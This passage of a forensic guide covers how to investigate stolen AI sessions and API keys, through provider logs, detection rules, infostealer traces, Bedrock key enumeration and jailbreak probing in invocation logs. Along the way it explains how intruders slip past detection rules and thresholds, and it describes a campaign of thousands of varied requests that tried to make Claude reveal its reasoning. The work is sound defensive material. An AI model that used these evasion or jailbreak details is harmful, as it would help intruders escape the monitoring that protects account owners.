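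An organisation can also lose evidence by accident through its retention settings. If it shortens its retention period for conversations, the Compliance API immediately stops returning older transcripts from Claude Code and Cowork on users' machines. Lengthening the period again does not restore expired transcripts. An intruder with administrative access could shorten the period on purpose. Anthropic records policy changes in the Activity Feed, but this only helps the organisation learn what it lost. Copies in the organisation's own archive would survive.

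### Gaps and misleading entries

An exported log can have gaps that look like quiet periods. Software that collects the Activity Feed usually requests events in consecutive blocks of time. If an event enters the index after its block has closed, no later request will pick it up. Anthropic advises overlapping the blocks by a few minutes, or requesting older blocks again, and then using event identifiers to remove duplicates.

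The feed doesn't provide a total count or a checksum. A company that may later have to prove its export was complete should therefore record where each run began and ended, how many records it collected, and when it collected them. For evidence that might go to a court or an insurer, Anthropic recommends storing each record with its source, the query that retrieved it, the time of the run, and a hash of the contents. Anyone can later recalculate the hash to check whether the record has changed.

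Several log entries are easy to misread. A "viewed" event means that a Claude app loaded the content, possibly in the background, so it does not prove that a person looked at it. A chat with no "deleted" event may still be gone, because the feed does not record deletions made under the retention policy. Some processes that Anthropic runs for a user appear as the user's own actions. Changes to Claude's stored memories currently show the IP address 0.0.0.0 regardless of who made them, which an investigator could mistake for an attempt to hide the real address.

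Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has left file names and titles out of these events, including events from before that date. The customer can still look up a name from the file's identifier, but only while the file exists. If an intruder uploads a document and then deletes it, the customer can no longer look up its name. A company that wants the names has to look them up as it collects the feed.

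### Prompts as personal data

Keeping every prompt forever would be easiest for investigators, but it would also create one of the most sensitive collections of data in the company, because employees put medical questions, legal drafts, customers' names and sometimes passwords into prompts. An outside intruder who found the archive would get this material without stealing any sessions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also includes insiders with privileged access to logs among the attackers that a company has to consider, and points out that data leaking from logs needs different protection from data leaking from the model.

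A reasonable compromise is to keep management logs for years and the text for a much shorter time, under separate permissions. The company should also log who reads the text. Anthropic's feed helps with this by recording each query to the Compliance API and the key used to make it. Eligible customers can also use their own encryption key for some of their data in Claude. Anthropic says that every operation it performs with that key appears in the customer's cloud audit log.

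If a customer holds its own encryption key and Anthropic cannot use it, requests for Claude Code and Cowork transcripts from users' machines fail, although the list of sessions remains available. A response team that disables every key it can find may therefore lose access to this evidence, so it should export the transcripts before disabling any keys.

Some customers buy zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses. In Anthropic's original version, which it now calls legacy zero data retention, the company stores neither after returning the response. If such a customer keeps no invocation log of its own, the only remaining copy of an intruder's prompts may be on the intruder's machine.

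Some data may remain even under a zero-retention arrangement, and an investigator should check for it. Anthropic may keep prompts and responses for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. Some features also store data. Data from batch jobs, which process many prompts together, stays for 29 days, and data from the tool that runs code may stay for up to 30. Uploaded files remain until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date. The data that remains may therefore depend on which features the intruder used.

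On Bedrock, developers can send a request with a setting that tells the service not to store the response, but AWS warns that some models may still retain the data for safety review, in a form the customer cannot retrieve. A customer who needs a guarantee against retention has to set the retention mode to "none". An investigator who finds no copy on the customer's side therefore cannot conclude that none exists, and it may be worth asking AWS.

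### Thirty-day retention and its replacement

Zero retention also makes misuse harder to detect. Someone looking for a jailbreak may try hundreds of rewordings of the same request. Each may look odd but harmless, and the pattern is visible only when they are compared. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping all prompts to the company's most capable models, and their outputs, for 30 days. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applied even to customers who had bought zero retention. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

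Thirty days of logs is enough to catch a burst of probing, but it would not have helped the company that discovered in November a theft from July. The policy was designed for detecting misuse as it happens, and a customer that relies on it as an archive will usually find that the logs it needs have been deleted.

Many businesses objected anyway. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports complaints that the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. OpenAI had announced a rival approach called Private Safety Processing in August, which is meant to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

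*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026. It can store prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated monitors analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Flags go directly to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee has to review the conversations.

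Anthropic argues that it needs stored data because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so it is not enough to check each exchange and immediately discard it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an operation against roughly 50 organisations used an AI agent to assign attack tasks to other agents and keep stolen credentials from one session to the next.

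The public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November. When the monitors find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer can retrieve the case from its own storage or through an API and load it into a SIEM, the system many companies use to collect and search their security logs. The case contains no prompts or responses. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's staff review the flagged transcripts themselves and report back to Anthropic.

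Under the 30-day rule, an approved reviewer at Anthropic could read a flagged conversation and recognise a prompt from another victim's account. Under the full version of the new system, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversation, so any human review of the text is up to the customer. A bank with a large security team may prefer that, but a smaller company may have nobody who knows what to do with a case it receives.

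The customer also becomes responsible for protecting the evidence. An intruder who takes over the customer's cloud account, not just its Claude login, might be able to delete the stored conversations. Separate administrators and a delay before deletion would reduce that risk.

Investigators should find out which options the company chose, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are each optional. Pogorelec lists the beta as available on Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's platform to follow. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, so it may be the better one to ask.

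Whether AWS still has the prompts from an intrusion can also depend on when it happened. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers get zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all traffic to the models concerned for up to 30 days for automated checks.

Anthropic's announcement includes many customer endorsements but no detection or false-alarm rates, so the system's accuracy at detecting stolen credentials is unknown. A company that adopts it still needs its own sign-in and device records, if only to check whether a flagged session belonged to an intruder.

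### Planning and testing the collection

Some records other than security logs are also worth keeping. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that an AI system leaves across seven stages of its life, from planning and data collection to use. Most of these traces, such as training data and checkpoints, have little bearing on a stolen session, but version history is relevant. If an intruder tried to extract an assistant's hidden instructions, the investigator has to compare its responses with the instructions in force at the time, which the developers may have rewritten since. If a company shared usage data with an analytics firm, that data can also survive after the company deletes its own copy.

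The catalogue works better as a checklist than as a complete inventory, because Staeves and colleagues stopped adding to it once at least three relevant publications had produced nothing new. They also warn that many of these traces have no established method of analysis. A record of an agent's decisions is worth keeping, but investigators may not be able to tell from it why the agent made them.

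The most practical advice comes from *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), a presentation by the head of the AWS team that helps customers during incidents. Saul says that customers often lack AI-specific evidence such as prompt logs and traces of agents' decisions, and that "if not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The title slide is dated 14 May 2025 but the copyright line reads 2026, so the advice may be more recent than the first date suggests.

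Saul recommends that a company first identify which AI systems its revenue, customers or legal duties depend on, then list the logs each system produces and how long each log is kept. The company can use this list to write a reference card that gives, for each business function, the questions an investigator would ask, the log that contains each answer and the query to run. An entry for a customer-service assistant might pair the question "Which customer records were accessed with this key?" with the tool-call log and a search by key identifier.

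He also wants an inventory of the credentials that belong to programs instead of people, including API keys, service accounts and the secrets that agents use to connect to one another. Each should have a human owner and a description of its normal use. Without this, an investigator who finds an unfamiliar key in a log may spend the first day working out whether it belongs to an intruder or to one of the organisation's own programs.

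The longest plausible time to detect an incident is a better guide to how long to keep logs than the company's mean detection time, which Saul suggests as a minimum. This applies at least to management logs, which are small and contain less private material than prompts. Logs are most likely to expire before the incidents that take longest to detect are found. If a company detects nine intrusions in ten days each and a tenth in 200, its mean is 29 days, and a 30-day log will have lost the start of the tenth.

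Saul's last step is to simulate an incident and have analysts practise retrieving the evidence. A modest version takes an afternoon. Someone sends a harmless test prompt with a company API key, and a week later an analyst who knows only the date tries to find the key, the machine, the prompt and the response. If the company in the opening example had done this in March, it would have discovered any missing invocation log four months before the theft.

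## Signs of an infected device or a stolen session

Most investigations start with a single anomaly, such as an automated sign-in alert, an employee's usage allowance running out unexpectedly, or a warning email from the provider. Teams usually check the sign-in records first, because searching them takes minutes, while examining a laptop properly can take days. They then examine the device, and after that they check outside sources such as stealer logs and the account's usage figures.

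### One session in two places

A session normally belongs to one browser on one device. If the same session appears on two devices, someone may be replaying a copied token. An investigator can see this only if the log identifies the session as well as the user.

Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, creates a session identifier when a user signs in and puts it into every token issued from that sign-in. Each token also has its own identifier. Microsoft says an investigator can search for the session identifier to list everything that happened in the session, or for the token identifier to find the requests made with one stolen token. Five logs currently include these identifiers: Entra's sign-in log and the logs for Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. None of these logs comes from an outside AI service, so an investigator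 has to match ChatGPT or Claude records by user, IP address and time.

Elastic, a company that sells log-search software, publishes the queries behind its alerts, and they are narrower than a reader would expect from their names. *Multiple Device Token Hashes for Single Okta Session* counts the values in Okta's log that identify a device. It fires only when one session has at least four different device values and two network addresses within about nine minutes. An intruder with one copied cookie would normally add only one device value to the owner's, so the alert would not fire. Elastic still labels the rule "Noise: High". Scripts and programs that obtain tokens on a user's behalf can also produce several device values in one session.

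Elastic's *Okta AiTM Session Cookie Replay* (2026) has the label "Noise: Low". According to its description, a second address or a suspicious program is enough to trigger it, but the query always requires a request from something other than an ordinary browser, such as the command-line tool curl. An intruder who loads the cookie into a normal browser would therefore not trigger it.

Elastic's rule *Microsoft Entra ID Session Reuse with Suspicious Graph Access* requires a sign-in and a Graph request from different addresses within the same five-minute block. That suits phishing, where the intruder often uses the session immediately. A session from a stealer log may not be sold for weeks, and by then there may be no recent sign-in to pair with the request.

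When a session's IP address changes, the usual innocent cause is a change of network. For example, an employee's phone may switch from Wi-Fi to mobile data as she leaves the office, or her VPN may reconnect through another city. Her device identifier should stay the same in both cases, so a new device identifier is stronger evidence of a stolen session than a new IP address.

An intruder can also avoid using the session at the same time as the owner. The easier way is to wait until the owner is asleep, but *MFAz* (2025), a paper on session hijacking, notes that an attacker could knock the owner offline so that the server never sees two simultaneous uses.

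If one device identifier appears under several operating systems, somebody has probably copied it, since a laptop rarely changes from macOS to Windows. Elastic's *Okta Multiple OS Names Detected for a Single DT Hash* treats this as a strong indication of theft, although applications may record no operating system for devices that the company does not manage, which can look like a change. Several separate sessions for one user are nearly worthless as evidence. Elastic's *Multiple Okta Sessions Detected for a Single User* explains that the user may simply have a phone and a laptop.

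### Location and browser checks

Microsoft has several alerts for sessions that look unusual for their owner. An "anomalous token" alert means a token has an unusual lifetime or someone used it from an unfamiliar place. "Atypical travel" is an impossible-travel check that also considers the user's past behaviour and ignores VPNs and places that colleagues regularly use. "Unfamiliar sign-in properties" compares the address, device, browser and location with the user's history.

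These comparisons need a history of the user's sign-ins. Microsoft gives the travel alert a learning period of 14 days or 10 sign-ins, whichever comes first, and switches off the unfamiliar-properties alert for at least five days for new users. It may switch that alert off again after a long absence. A new employee therefore has less protection for a while, and so may one just back from parental leave. Customers without Microsoft's premium licence see only that Microsoft detected an "additional risk", with no explanation.

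A browser fingerprint is the combination of details that a website can read about a browser, such as its version, language, time zone, screen size and fonts. A sudden change during a session may mean that the session has moved to another machine, but a browser update or a newly connected monitor can also cause one.

Location and fingerprint checks rely on information that a visitor can fake. A website receives the address of whichever machine made the last connection, along with the details that the browser reports. A proxy changes the address, and a modified browser can report any screen size or time zone its user wants. The checks therefore test whether a visitor resembles the owner, and a stealer log may contain much of the information needed to imitate the owner. Criminals use "anti-detect" browsers to do this. Okta shows one with fields for the stolen session and the proxy on the same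 screen.

The best proxy for an intruder is the victim's own computer. SpyCloud's *On the Hunt for Ghost(Socks)* describes an add-on for the Lumma infostealer that routes the intruder's traffic through the infected machine. The traffic then reaches the AI service from the employee's usual home IP address, so it won't set off a travel alarm. Synthient's *GhostSocks* (2025) traces the add-on to an October 2023 advertisement on a Russian crime forum, which promoted its ability to bypass anti-fraud checks.

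A provider's log that contains only the employee's address does not rule out an intruder, because an add-on on the employee's device can relay the intruder's requests. But this method leaves more evidence on the device, since the add-on has to keep running and stay connected to a relay server. If the AI service received requests from the laptop's address while the laptop had no browser or agent open, the investigator should look for a proxy on it. Other devices in the home may share the address, so they need checking as well.

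Device-bound session credentials are much harder to imitate, but the AI service has to support them.

### Activity without a sign-in, and new credentials

Activity in an AI account on a day when the identity provider recorded no sign-in may mean that an intruder replayed the service's own cookie. It may also come from a long session, since an employee who signed in on Monday may still be working in the same session on Thursday. The investigator should therefore look back at least as far as the service's maximum session length before calling a sign-in missing. This check will not reveal an intruder who works on a day when the owner has just signed in.

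Searching only the sign-in log can also make a real alert look baseless. Microsoft warns that some of its alerts, including "anomalous token", may have no matching entry there, and advises checking the audit log and office application records as well.

The identity provider's audit log records new devices and second factors. An intruder may add one to get back in after the stolen session ends. The entry may also come from the owner setting up a new phone, which they can usually confirm in a minute. An intruder who only wants to send prompts for a few days can avoid this sign by adding neither.

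A new second factor can be far more suspicious when it follows a credential-theft alert. Elastic's rule *Stolen Credentials Used to Login to Okta Account After MFA Reset* requires a credential-theft alert on a Windows machine, then a change to the same user's second factor, then a sign-in, all within 12 hours. An employee who replaces her phone on the day her antivirus software raises a false alarm could also trigger the rule, but that should be rare. The rule works only if security software detects the theft.

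### Traces on the device

The most useful device evidence is a record of which program opened the browser's cookies. Google (2024) explained how to get this record from Windows. Chrome encrypts its cookies with a key that Windows protects under the user's login, and any program running as that user can request that Windows unlock the key. Windows can log each request as event 16385, which includes the requesting program's process ID and a label for the data, such as "Google Chrome". Event 4688 records the name and process ID of each program as it starts. An investigator can match the process IDs in the two events to identify the program that unlocked the key.

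Google tested the method with a password stealer written in Python, and the combined events showed Python unlocking Chrome's data. Windows reuses process IDs, so the investigator has to use the latest program start with the matching ID before the unlocking event. Two larger limits are that Windows does not save event 16385 by default, so the company must have turned it on before the theft, and that malware can pass as Chrome by injecting itself into Chrome or using its file name.

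This method will not detect theft of a login that a coding agent keeps in plaintext, because reading the file requires no decryption. To detect that theft, Windows has to audit access to the file itself. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, explains that administrators must enable this auditing in general and then for each folder they want to watch. Auditing a few specific folders produces fewer false alarms than auditing a browser's whole directory.

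Security Arsenal's *Infostealers Targeting Claude Accounts* (2026) offers experimental rules for detecting programs that access browser cookie stores or Claude Code's credential file. Backup software, security scanners and developers looking at their own files can all trigger them. The credential-file rule exempts Node, the program that runs most JavaScript tools, because Claude Code may run on it. A malicious npm package like codexui-android would also run on Node, so it would be exempt too. The rules also use an event category that normally covers file creation, so they may miss a thief who only reads the file. Before relying on the rules, a team should open the credential file with a harmless script and check whether an alert appears.

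Browser history and the downloads folder may show how the malware arrived. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that one recipient of Anthropic's warning traced the infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum. A recent unofficial download gives the investigator a file to examine and a likely date of infection. It does not show that the file was malicious, since many people install unofficial software without infecting their devices. This evidence may also be missing because the user cleared the history or the malware deleted its installer.

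Network records may show the stolen data leaving. Security Arsenal says infostealers send it within seconds of collecting it, often through Telegram, and suggests examining the ten minutes after a suspicious program opens the credential files. The stealer logs that Okta studied average about 1.2 megabytes per machine, so an alarm for large uploads would miss them and be set off by harmless backups and video calls. The name of the program and the age of the destination's domain are more informative than upload size, though malware can send data through a well-known cloud service to look ordinary.

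### What a clean malware scan leaves open

A scan may miss a past infection because many infostealers need only a few minutes to copy data and can then delete themselves. A scan in November, for example, may find no trace of a theft in July. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes at length a warning in which Anthropic told recipients that a computer they used was likely infected and "may have been for some time."

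Some malware never saves a file that a scanner could find. Hackread's *Fake Anthropic Sites Deliver Fileless Infostealer to Claude Code Users* describes an attack on people trying to install Claude Code. The malware's loader disabled the Windows feature that checks scripts for malicious code, then downloaded a 17-megabyte script and ran it in memory. Researchers believe the attackers made the script that large to crash automated analysis systems.

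A scanner may also fail to recognise a newly altered copy of known malware. Even after an infostealer is removed, a proxy it installed may keep running. SpyCloud found copies of one such proxy, GhostSocks, that restart on their own.

The team may have scanned the wrong machine, since the login could have leaked from an employee's home computer or from a server. A clean scan should therefore lower suspicion of a device only slightly. Records of program starts and file access for the whole period are better grounds for clearing it, if the company was collecting them.

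### Stealer logs and provider warnings

Some companies monitor criminal forums and Telegram channels for their employees' data, or pay a specialist to do so. If they find a stealer log that contains a session token for an employee's AI account, someone copied that session, even if scans of the device find nothing. The rest of the log may also identify the infected computer.

The main difficulty is working out when a log was stolen. Criminals repackage old logs, so a file posted yesterday may come from a laptop that the employee threw away two years ago. The investigator should check the token's issue date, if it is readable, and compare the machine's details with the company's inventory. This kind of monitoring can miss a log that an intruder uses privately or buys before anyone posts it, so finding no log is only weak evidence that no device was infected.

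Teams should also know what data their monitoring service checks. Microsoft compares stolen passwords with the organisation's current ones and raises a "leaked credentials" alert only when they match. The alert is reliable evidence of an exposed password, but it doesn't cover stolen cookies. If an employee changed her password after the infection, no alert would appear, even though a cookie in the same stealer log might still work.

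A provider can detect misuse that nobody else sees. In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed Claude users whose sessions intruders had been using. Zorz reports that the email listed the malware involved across the whole campaign: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. It did not identify the malware on any particular machine. Phones and tablets did not appear to be involved, so recipients could start by checking their computers.

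Anthropic has not explained how it distinguished intruders from owners, or how often it was wrong. A user who shares an account with a colleague abroad might look much like a victim. An intruder who makes few requests through a proxy near the owner is probably less likely to be noticed than one who uses up the whole allowance.

Zorz also warns of fake emails that copy Anthropic's. In the genuine email, Anthropic said it had signed the user out and removed the saved payment card. A recipient can check both by opening Claude without clicking a link in the email. If the session still works and the card is still there, the email may be fake.

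### Usage that drains while the owner is away

The account owner is sometimes the first to notice signs of a stolen session. Anthropic told affected users that stolen sessions were the likely cause if their usage limits seemed to refill and then drain while they were not using Claude. The account's usage page shows this, but may not show which device caused it.

An unexpected receipt for usage credits may be the first sign of an intruder that an account owner sees. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains that subscribers can buy these credits to keep working after they reach a limit, and can set the account to buy more automatically when the balance runs low. An intruder can spend the credits and trigger further purchases, so the owner can lose more than the monthly subscription fee.

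A coding agent left running overnight, a scheduled job, or a colleague who shares the login can also use up an account's allowance. The owner can check for these by stopping them all and seeing whether usage continues. Unexplained usage works best as a sign of people who want free computing, and is likely to miss a prober who sends only a few prompts.

### Microsoft's playbook as a checklist

Microsoft's token-theft playbook gives a workable order for many of these checks. The right-hand column lists what else an investigation of an AI account needs.

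| Step | What Microsoft advises | What to add for an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Begin from a user's report, a sign-in record or an automated alert | Accept a provider's warning or unexplained usage as a reason to start |
| Ask the user | Assume a breach if nobody can confirm that the activity was legitimate | Ask about agents left running and logins copied between machines |
| Examine the account | Look for new devices, new second factors, changed privileges and new mailbox rules | Look for new API keys, connected tools, higher spending limits and changed log settings |
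| Find other victims | Search all accounts for the suspect address and user agent | Search the AI service's activity log too, and ask the provider about other customers |
| Examine the device | Review alerts, suspicious programs, browser extensions and outgoing connections | Check coding agents' folders, including those on personal computers |
| List what was exposed | Find the files and code that the intruder opened, and any passwords in them | Include chats, uploaded files and the data that connected tools could reach |
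| Repeat | Continue until the search finds no more affected accounts or devices | Follow every API key found along the way |

Mailbox rules are relevant to an AI investigation because an intruder could use one to hide the provider's warnings and receipts. The intruder may also be able to get back into the AI account through the email account, and Anthropic told victims to secure their email.

The playbook's searches cover only Microsoft's logs, and it doesn't mention any AI service. A team that followed it literally could revoke an employee's Microsoft sessions but leave her Claude session active. The playbook is weakest for API keys, because an intruder who uses one never signs in. Rubín argues that the response to an infostealer infection has to include AI sessions, the credentials that agents use for connected tools, and any company information in saved conversations. Microsoft concedes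 that investigators sometimes cannot find the root cause.

### No published error rates

No published study appears to measure how often token-replay detection catches a stolen session, or how often it flags an innocent user. Microsoft says its anomalous-token alert has become less noisy but still has a "higher than normal chance" of false positives at low and medium risk levels. Elastic also labels noise informally.

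An older Microsoft post reports that, after a change to the company's model, the number of low-risk sign-ins in general fell by more than 60% and the precision of the alerts, meaning the share that are correct, improved by 100%. That could be an increase from 40% to 80%, which would help an analyst, or from 2% to 4%, which would be of little use.

The missing numbers matter because stolen sessions are rare compared with ordinary ones. Suppose a company has 20,000 sessions a day and a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand. The detector will produce about 600 false alerts in a month. If intruders replay two sessions that month and the detector catches both, only about one alert in 300 is real. An analyst who treated each alert as proof would nearly always be wrong, despite the detector's low error rate.

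A company can at least test its own system by replaying a test account's session from a second machine, with permission, and recording which alerts appear and how long they take. It should repeat the test with a browser and proxy that resemble the owner's, since a test from an obviously different machine will make the detector look better than it is. Counting the alerts that turn out to be innocent gives a rough idea of how common false alarms are.

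### How much each indicator proves

This list ranks the signs from strongest to weakest. The ranking is a judgement, since there are no error rates to base it on, and it assumes that the team has verified the fact behind each sign, for example by confirming that a warning really came from the provider.

| Indicator | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A recent session token for the account in a stealer log | Someone copied the session | Whether anyone used it |
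| An unknown program unlocked browser cookies and then sent data out | Theft from that device at that time | Which logins it took and who used them |
| The provider's warning of misuse | Someone else probably used the account | Where the login leaked |
| One session on two devices at once | Replay of the session | Whether the owner or a script moved it |
| A second factor or device that the owner does not recognise | Someone else may have a way back in | How they first got in |
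| Usage that drains while the owner is away | Something is using the account | Whether it is the owner's own program |
| A recent unofficial download | A possible route for malware | Whether the file was malicious |
| Impossible travel, an unfamiliar address or a changed fingerprint | The connection or browser looks different | Almost any reason for the difference |
| Several sessions for one user | Very little | Nearly everything |

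The stealer log ranks first because it is hard to think of an innocent way for a live token to end up in one. The next entry, a program reading browser data, is nearly as strong a sign, but security software and migration tools sometimes do this too, so someone has to identify the program.

Strong evidence that a session token was stolen does not prove that anyone used it. A company may find an employee's token in a stealer log but no sign that anyone bought it. It should still end the session immediately, because waiting for proof of use gives a buyer more time to use the token. An unfamiliar IP address alone rarely justifies taking away an employee's laptop, but it is reason enough to call her and ask where she is.

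## Signs of probing in the model's own logs

If the employee cannot explain the unfamiliar address, the next step is to examine the requests her account sent to the model. This reveals more if someone logged the prompts, but an intruder who is only testing a key leaves traces even if no one did.

### Testing what a key can reach

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, intruders tend to test a newly bought Amazon Bedrock key in a predictable order. They confirm that the key can reach the service, check whether the victim company records prompts and, if it does not, start calling models. Sysdig's 2024 account of LLMjacking, which CTFIoT's *LLMjacking* reposts, adds that intruders looked up quotas and otherwise did only enough to learn what the credentials could do.

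Each check is a call to AWS, so CloudTrail can record it along with the key's identifier. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* points investigators to CloudTrail's event history, which shows the last 90 days of management events in a region.

Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* detects part of this sequence. It fires when a long-term access key lists the available models and then successfully calls one within 15 minutes. Long-term keys, whose identifiers begin with AKIA, belong to individual user accounts and work until someone disables them. Programs in production mostly run under roles with short-lived credentials. Elastic rates the alert as high severity because it considers the combination unusual, but it gives no figures for how often legitimate users trigger the rule.

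The most likely false alarm is an engineer trying Bedrock for the first time from her own laptop, since she would list the models and then send a test prompt. Elastic advises comparing the IP address and user agent with those the key's owner normally uses, then looking for a burst of calls after the first one.

The rule also misses some intruders. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, a study by the cloud security company Permiso, found that intruders often try a model without listing the available ones first, to see whether it answers. In Permiso's sample log entry, AWS denies such a call because the account has no access to that model. Elastic's rule requires both a successful listing and a successful call, so it would miss this attempt. It would also miss an intruder who lists the models one day and calls one the next.

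Permiso learned this from a honeypot, a decoy account meant to attract intruders. In June 2024 its researchers left an AWS key in a file on GitHub, and within minutes people were trying it on Bedrock. Over the next six weeks, actors on twelve networks made nine kinds of Bedrock call. Permiso lists five calls that should never come from a long-term key, because AWS normally makes them for someone using its web console. Four of the five appeared in the honeypot. The table adds three other calls that intruders make.

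| Call in CloudTrail | What it does | Why it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| GetFoundationModelAvailability | Checks whether the account can use a model | Should come only from the web console |
| GetUseCaseForModelAccess and PutUseCaseForModelAccess | Read or submit the form that justifies access | Should come only from the web console |
| CreateFoundationModelAgreement and PutFoundationModelEntitlement | Request access to a model | Should come only from the web console |
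| GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration | Reads whether Bedrock records prompts | A program that only needs answers has no use for it |
| ListFoundationModels | Lists the models on offer | Weak alone, stronger if a model call follows |
| InvokeModel, with access denied | Tries a model that the account cannot use | A working program already knows which model it needs |

The user agent can also help. People sign in to the console with a password, so requests made with a long-term key should rarely have a browser's user agent. In one of Permiso's log entries, an intruder's script used such a key with a user agent for Chrome on Windows. Permiso is also suspicious of requests to Bedrock that use a long-term key and have no user agent.

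The logs may show that someone checked the logging settings and then did nothing else. Permiso reports that oai-reverse-proxy, a popular program for relaying requests through other people's keys, refuses by default to use a key if prompt logging is on. So an intruder may have given up on using the account's models, but they still have the key and can use it for other AWS services. A company's own compliance scanner may also read this setting, though it probably does so on a schedule and never calls a model afterwards.

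In the honeypot, one actor's calls rose sharply on 5 August, 41 days after the key went onto GitHub, and the account answered more than 75,000 prompts over two days. AWS blocked the activity about 35 hours after the increase. A volume alert would not have fired before the increase, although the odd calls were already in the log.

AWS objected that Permiso had deliberately ignored its security advice, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. AWS had warned Permiso about the exposed key on the first day. In October 2024, AWS began blocking several of the listed calls when they are made with keys it knows are exposed. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes a group that used the method against real companies that November, calling Bedrock models in several organisations' accounts with stolen long-term keys. The list of calls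 is two years old, so a team should check it against AWS's current documentation before building alerts on it.

When the keys are for an AI company's own service, the company can spot this testing more easily than a customer can, because it sees requests made with every customer's keys. An engineer exploring a new service has no reason to list models with thirty customers' keys in an hour.

### Repeated refusals and small changes

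In an invocation log, a search for a jailbreak looks like a run of nearly identical prompts, each slightly changed, most of which trigger refusals or safety flags. The investigator should first look for where the refusals stop, since the model's answer there may show what the prober obtained.

If nobody kept the text, token counts can provide weak evidence of probing. Refusals are usually short, so sixty calls that each send about 900 tokens and return fewer than 100, followed by one that returns 2,000, could come from someone searching for a jailbreak or from a developer repairing a broken template.

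Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a search of this kind. An AI laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A log of these events would show varied requests with many refusals, followed by a much higher volume of similar requests with few refusals. An alert that only counts refusals would therefore stop firing just as the attack began to succeed. It is better to compare later prompts with the ones that got through during the search.

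Honest users also rephrase requests that a model has refused, and a company's automated tests can send hundreds of similar prompts. Before treating such a burst as hostile, an investigator should ask whether a test was running.

Microsoft's Copilot logs have a field called JailbreakDetected. According to TechInformed's report on Microsoft's playbook, a value of "true" marks a potential attempt and does not confirm an attack. The playbook also treats more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour as an outlier worth checking, but power users, automated workflows and testing can all exceed that number. A patient prober could stay below it by making 40 attempts an hour, which adds up to 320 in an eight-hour day.

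Microsoft (2026) puts these signals last. Investigators first establish who used the assistant and when, then which files it opened, and then interpret any jailbreak flag in that context. A flag on a prompt that opened no files matters less than one followed by a search through the finance department's folders.

Other tools use the flag differently. Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts*, a rule for a widely used log-search product, is off by default. When enabled, it creates a risk event, which adds to the evidence about a user without alerting an analyst directly. A community-contributed query on KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page counts flags within each conversation over a day and treats two or more as a multi-turn jailbreak attempt. Someone who works on security could easily reach two in their ordinary work. The query would also miss a prober who starts a new conversation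 for every attempt, so it is useful to also count flags for each user.

### How many flags justify an alarm

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose an honest user sends 200 prompts a day and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand. The user can expect 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 false flags a day. If every prompt has the same small chance of a flag, independently of the others, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of five or more in a day:

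1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2 + 0.2³/6 + 0.2⁴/24) ≈ 0.0000023

That is about 2.3 in a million. Among 100,000 such users, an alarm set at five flags would go off wrongly about 0.23 times a day, or once every four to five days, which an analyst could easily handle. A prober who sent 200 prompts a day and drew flags on 5% of them would average ten flags a day and set off the alarm on about 97% of days.

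But some users get far more false flags than others. A security researcher who studies malware, or a biologist who works on toxins, may write prompts all day that resemble misuse. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 users are like this, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of their prompts. Each would get an average of four false flags a day and have about a 37% chance of reaching five. Together they would cause about 185 false alarms a day, around 800 times as many as in the first calculation. The average false-flag rate for all 100,000 users would rise only from 0.10% to about 0.11%, so a company that knew only the average would not expect the extra alarms.

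The independence assumption can also fail for an ordinary user. If the classifier wrongly flags her prompt and she presses "retry" four times, that one prompt may produce five flags. Counting identical prompts once would prevent this, but it would also hide a prober who resends the same request hoping for a different answer, so the repeats are worth counting separately.

It helps to compare each user's activity with their own history. A toxin researcher may normally trigger four flags a day, so a jump to thirty would justify a phone call. Exempting researchers altogether would be a mistake, because accounts with looser safeguards are especially attractive to thieves.

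*Let Them Steal* (2026), a study of traps for people who copy models, warns that error rates for single queries can understate the risk of false alarms for heavy users. In its simulation of 500 harmless sessions of 50 queries each, the detector raised a false alarm in 4.2% of sessions at one threshold and 1.3% at a stricter one. At the 4.2% rate, a person who ran one such session a day would expect a false alarm about every 24 days.

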